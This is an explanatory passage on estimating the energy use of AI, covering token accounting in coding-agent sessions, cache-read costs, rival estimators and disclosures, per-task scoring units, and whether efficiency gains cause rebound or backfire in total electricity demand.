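Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In 42 sessions, the engineer set 752 tasks and the model processed 992 million tokens. Anthropic's usage records divide them into four classes:

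| Class | What the model does | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | Reuses stored keys and values from earlier text | 94.75% |
| Cache writes | Processes new text and stores its keys and values | 4.87% |
| Output | Writes new tokens | 0.36% |
| Uncached input | Processes new text without storing it | 0.02% |

The total counts the same text many times. If an agent sends back a 100,000-token conversation 20 times, that adds two million tokens of cache reads. Average cache reads per step rose from 70,000 tokens at the start of a session to 372,000 near the end. They rose only 1.4-fold within a single task, so most of the text came from earlier tasks. Requests for an explanation typically took 182,000 tokens, although the agent used no tools in 73 per cent of them.

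A cached token skips prefill, but the accelerator still has to read its keys and values for every token the model writes:

data read = context tokens × bytes stored per token × output tokens

A typical request in the study had about 154,000 tokens of context and 389 of output. If the model stored its context as Llama 3 70B does, at a third of a megabyte per token, the cache would take up 50 gigabytes. The accelerator would read it once per output token, or about 20 terabytes in total. An H100 at full power would need about six seconds and 1.1 watt-hours for those reads, almost five times the energy of a median Gemini prompt. Reading the same cache to write only ten tokens would take about a fortieth of the energy, so no fixed figure per cached token can be right.

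Vartziotis and colleagues put the energy for the cached tokens in that request at 3.7 watt-hours, and estimate that processing them as new text would add another 9.3 watt-hours. The 9.3 is probably too high, because their estimator uses six operations per weight for each token, as in training, instead of two. Using two would lower it to about 5.4 watt-hours.

They compared their estimates for the ten weeks with one from EcoLogits, an open-source tool that calculates a request's GPU energy from the model's size and the number of output tokens:

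| Estimator | Energy |
|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 9.9 kWh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, cached tokens free | 36.8 kWh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, cached tokens read from memory | 248 kWh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, cached tokens processed as new | 456 kWh |

The estimate of 248 kilowatt-hours could be anywhere from 105 to 585, depending on how large Anthropic's models are. Nobody has checked either estimator against measured energy for such long contexts. Vartziotis and colleagues' model had been tested on prompts of 500 tokens, and the typical context here is about 300 times as long.

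They tested the mechanism on three open models. The time per output token grew almost linearly with context length, and in the two models that kept their cache, it was about the same whether or not the context came from the cache. This is good evidence that cached tokens take time to read, but it doesn't show how much energy reading them uses. Assuming the reads use energy at the rate of an H100 at full power would cut the lower estimate from 105 kilowatt-hours to 33. That is still more than four times EcoLogits' lower estimate, so a gap remains, though its size is uncertain.

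In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather analysed his own Claude Code records and found a similar mix. Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96 per cent of them cache reads. He assumed that a cached token uses a tenth as much energy as a new one, the ratio in Anthropic's prices, and estimated his total use at about 170 kilowatt-hours, with a range of 70 to 330. Multiplying his prompts by the published chatbot figures would have given 0.3 kilowatt-hours. His estimate works out at 0.05 watt-hours per thousand tokens, compared with 0.25 in the other study, so a company cannot get a reliable energy figure from a total token count alone.

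Vartziotis and colleagues also estimated how much energy would have been used if every task had started in a new session. Their estimate fell by 61 per cent, from 248 to 97 kilowatt-hours. The real saving would be smaller, because an agent that has lost earlier context may need extra calls to find the same information.

This change would look worse on a score per token processed, so a developer who followed that score would keep sessions long. The number of tokens would fall from 999 million to 300 million (including the subagents' reported use), but energy would fall by a smaller proportion, so the energy per thousand tokens would rise from 0.25 to 0.32 watt-hours. Energy per output token or per task would fall, because the new sessions would use less energy for the same number of output tokens and tasks.

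Token counts can themselves be wrong. Claude Code's logs repeat the usage figures for each part of a response, so adding up every line roughly doubles the total. The main log also undercounts subagents, which are separate copies of the assistant that take over part of a task, because it records only each subagent's last call. For 106 subagents it showed 6.0 million tokens, while their own logs showed 59.8 million. Correcting this undercount and adding the subagents that ran in the background raised the energy estimate by only 5 per cent, because subagents did a small part of the work and mostly used a small model. The error would be larger for a company that sends more work to subagents or runs them on large models.

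### What does the figure for one prompt include?

Google's 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt would have been 0.10 if Elsworth and colleagues had counted only accelerators and chosen the data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Each line of this table adds something to the line above it:

| What the figure covers | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 Wh |
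| Accelerators in all data centres | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory as well | 0.20 Wh |
| Idle machines as well | 0.22 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead as well | 0.24 Wh |

Even the last figure leaves out networks, users' devices and training. Epoch AI estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

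Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt depends on its purchases of clean electricity, which SCI excludes. The same prompt would cause about 0.09 grams at the 345 grams per kilowatt-hour of the grids that supply Google's data centres. The water figure of 0.26 millilitres covers only cooling. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that researchers object that it omits the water used by power stations. If generating a kilowatt-hour consumed 2 litres, that would add 0.48 millilitres per prompt, almost twice Google's figure.

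A score based on the grid average can also be too low if a data centre generates its own power. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, roughly 30 per cent of planned US data-centre capacity is to have its own generators, nearly three-quarters of them running on gas. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes emissions of 640 grams per kilowatt-hour for on-site gas generation. A company that used a grid average of 350 grams for a data centre running on its own gas generators would report just over half the emissions from that data centre's electricity.

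Google's median also leaves out how much energy the heaviest prompts use, so multiplying it by the number of prompts doesn't give Google's total. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Suppose 10 per cent of prompts go to a model that averages 0.1 watt-hours, 80 per cent to one that averages 0.24 and 10 per cent to one that averages 5. The median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 0.70. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, and Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very heavy prompts distort the mean.

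EcoLogits and the AI Energy Score leaderboard answer different questions from Google's study:

| | EcoLogits | AI Energy Score | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Estimates energy from model size and output tokens | Measures open models on H100s, one request at a time | Measures its own production machines |
| Energy for reading the prompt | No | Yes, for the test prompts | Yes |
| Host processors and memory | Yes | No | Yes |
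| Idle machines | No | No | Yes |
| Cooling and other overhead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making the hardware | Yes | No | Yes, in the carbon figure |
| Training | No | No | No |

The Green Software Foundation reviewed the AI Energy Score and EcoLogits before writing SCI for AI. It considers the AI Energy Score a fair way to compare models because every model runs on the same hardware, but warns that the parts the score omits can add 30 per cent or more. EcoLogits has the advantage of covering closed models.

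An energy figure will be too low if it counts only part of the system, or too high if it comes from a test without batching. Elsworth and colleagues cite two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B that differ sixfold, at about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that prominent public estimates overstate the energy for ordinary requests by a factor of 4 to 20, largely because they assume conditions unlike those of a busy commercial service.

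### What have the providers disclosed?

Better data would have to come from the providers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query in June 2025 but didn't explain what it included. In July 2025, the French AI company Mistral published a life cycle assessment that gave 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer. Google's study followed in August. Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference* that these disclosures differ in boundaries, workloads and units. For example, Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, but only about 12 times what Google's would be without its purchases of clean electricity.

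Disclosure improved little in 2026. In March, Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* found that only two of the companies it covered, OpenAI and Google, had disclosed energy per query. In August, Hausfather noted that Anthropic had published no figures per prompt or per token.

The Sustainable AI Group responded in September with CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. The group tested more than 20 open models under realistic conditions and matched the closed models to them by observed performance. Its estimates include idle machines, cooling and hardware manufacturing. In its announcement, the group says any trustworthy measurement from a provider should replace its own estimate. For Gemini models, which run on TPUs, it already relies on Google's disclosure.

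### Does the unit count finished work?

By CLEER's estimates, a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy one uses more than 100 times as much. Agent sessions differ from one another almost as much. Hausfather's median session used about 600 watt-hours. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) also used token counts to scale up published chatbot figures, and Couch's median session came to 41 watt-hours, according to Skeptical Science. Hausfather's sessions involved about 17 times as many tokens.

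Sorting the work by type doesn't help much, because the type of task explained 6 per cent of the variation in token use in Vartziotis and colleagues' data. The number of steps, the position in the session and the choice of model together explained 89 per cent. A company's average for "fixing a bug" would therefore mostly reflect how its engineers organise their sessions.

SCI for AI scores agents per workflow execution, which avoids some of these problems, but an execution can fail. Suppose an agent uses 50 watt-hours per execution and half of its executions fail, so users need two on average, or 100 watt-hours, to finish a task. If the developer adds a checking step that uses 10 watt-hours and prevents the failures, the energy per finished task falls to 60 watt-hours, but the score worsens from 50 to 60 per execution. To reflect the improvement, the score has to be per finished task, just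 as energy per correct answer counts only correct answers.

Developers also decide what counts as one workflow. A developer who splits one workflow into two cuts the score per execution in half without saving any electricity. A company can prevent this by defining the unit as something its users want, such as a resolved support request, and keeping that definition when it redesigns the agent.

Some of the energy may be used outside the boundary that the company measures. The Green Software Foundation gives the example of booking a restaurant table. A customer's AI voice agent could phone the restaurant's AI voice agent, or the customer's app could send the booking straight to the restaurant's system. The second way needs far less computation, but if the company behind the customer's agent scores only that agent, it misses half of the saving. The Foundation concedes that accounting for such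 chains is still at an early stage.

### Can total energy use rise while the score falls?

Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google cut the energy used for its median text prompt by a factor of 33. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. (*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports a 47-fold fall in energy, but that figure is for emissions from electricity, which also reflects cleaner supplies.) Part of the fall in energy could also come from sending more prompts to smaller models, because of how Google calculates the median.

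Nobody outside Google can tell whether Gemini's total electricity use for text rose or fell. If the number of prompts grew more than 33-fold and the mix of prompts stayed the same, the total was higher than a year earlier. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* graded Google's study B minus, partly because it gives no totals. The Decoder described Google's comparison of a prompt to nine seconds of television as classic PR, since the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts a day.

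The industry's total electricity use is rising. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3 per cent. The trade publication Enlit reports from the same research that consumption in AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent, even though energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

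If both figures applied to the same work, those data centres would have done 15 times as many tasks as the year before. The real number is probably lower, because the tenfold fall applies to a task of fixed difficulty and people have moved on to harder ones. Data centres also train models, and a figure per task leaves out that training. Still, use has grown very fast. The IEA shows a several-fold rise between April 2025 and April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026.

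AI's share of all energy use is still small. Ostrovsky puts it at a few per cent of US electricity, less than lighting. But *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a forecast that all US data centres' share of the country's electricity will rise from about 5 per cent in 2025 to between 9 and 17 per cent in 2030.

### Does efficiency cause the growth?

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. If total resource use rises as a result, economists call it backfire, or the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because coal power had become worth using for more purposes.

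How far use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 per cent. If energy per task falls by a factor of k and the price falls equally, then

new energy use / old energy use = k^(elasticity − 1)

With an elasticity below 1, total energy use falls, though by less than it would have without the rebound. Above 1, it rises. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, and the table shows what a tenfold gain in efficiency would do at four of the elasticities:

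| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Use | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A study of standard and discounted spare machines | 3.2 times | −68% |
| 0.63 | Lowest average in a study of virtual machines | 4.3 times | −57% |
| 0.94 | Highest average in the same study | 8.7 times | −13% |
| 1.2 | Amazon's early cloud, 2013 | 16 times | +58% |

Three of the four imply a large rebound without backfire. None of them is for AI, whose customers may respond differently to price. The last row is close to the 50 per cent growth in AI-focused data centres, but that may well be a coincidence, since the number of users, model quality and investment all changed at the same time.

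The case for backfire in AI rests on the idea that demand has no natural limit. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency used to save energy because people needed only a finite amount of computing. A reasoning model can often give a better answer to the same question by using more computation, so cheaper tokens lead to more tokens per question as well as more questions. For example, few people would let a coding agent read hundreds of millions of tokens if each one cost what it did in 2023.

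In a 2022 paper cited by *Expert Assessment* (2025), Meta researchers reported that the company's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". Hausfather makes a similar argument about chips. The number of calculations they perform per joule has increased about 150-fold since 2016, but AI's total energy use has not fallen. He estimates that his eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kilowatt-hours on 2020 hardware, instead of 170. But he would hardly have done all of it at 2020 prices, so the difference of 780 kilowatt-hours overstates what efficiency saved.

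There is also evidence that efficiency can limit total energy use. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that, over one period, the workload of data centres grew by 340 per cent while their energy use grew by only 20 to 70 per cent. The workload became 4.4 times as large, so energy per unit of work fell by 61 to 73 per cent. Total energy use still rose, but it would have more than quadrupled if the workload had grown as much without these improvements.

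Newer models may not be more efficient than older ones. CLEER found no meaningful relationship between a closed model's release date and its energy use when every model handled the same number of tokens. This is compatible with Google's results, because companies can provide the same capability with less energy each year while also releasing larger models. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and the demand they attract have outweighed the savings. On that account, people use more AI mainly because it can do more, and much of the growth would have happened without cheaper tokens.

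The rebound also depends on how a developer saves energy. Ostrovsky notes that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compared with hardware. If electricity made up 10 per cent of the price, halving its use alone would cut the price by 5 per cent. Even at an elasticity of 1.2, use of the AI would rise by about 6 per cent and total energy would still fall by 47 per cent. Lowering an accelerator's clock speed during decoding saves electricity in this way. Batching and smaller models also free accelerators for other work, so they can lower the price much more and cause a larger rebound.

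A partial rebound is therefore very likely, and backfire is possible but unproven. Showing backfire would require data on how customers responded when the price changed but the model stayed the same. Providers have such data because they often change the price of a model already on sale, but a study would also have to separate the effect of price from ordinary growth in demand.

The Green Software Foundation designed SCI to guide engineers, so it leaves total emissions to corporate reports. This is reasonable for a single team, because engineers can shorten an agent's context but usually can't decide how many customers the company has. A score based on totals would penalise them for making a popular product.

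The defence is weaker for a company that publishes only the score. Its customers can see that a request causes fewer emissions than last year, but they can't tell whether the service's total emissions have fallen. The company could easily publish the total as well, since it needs that figure to calculate the score.
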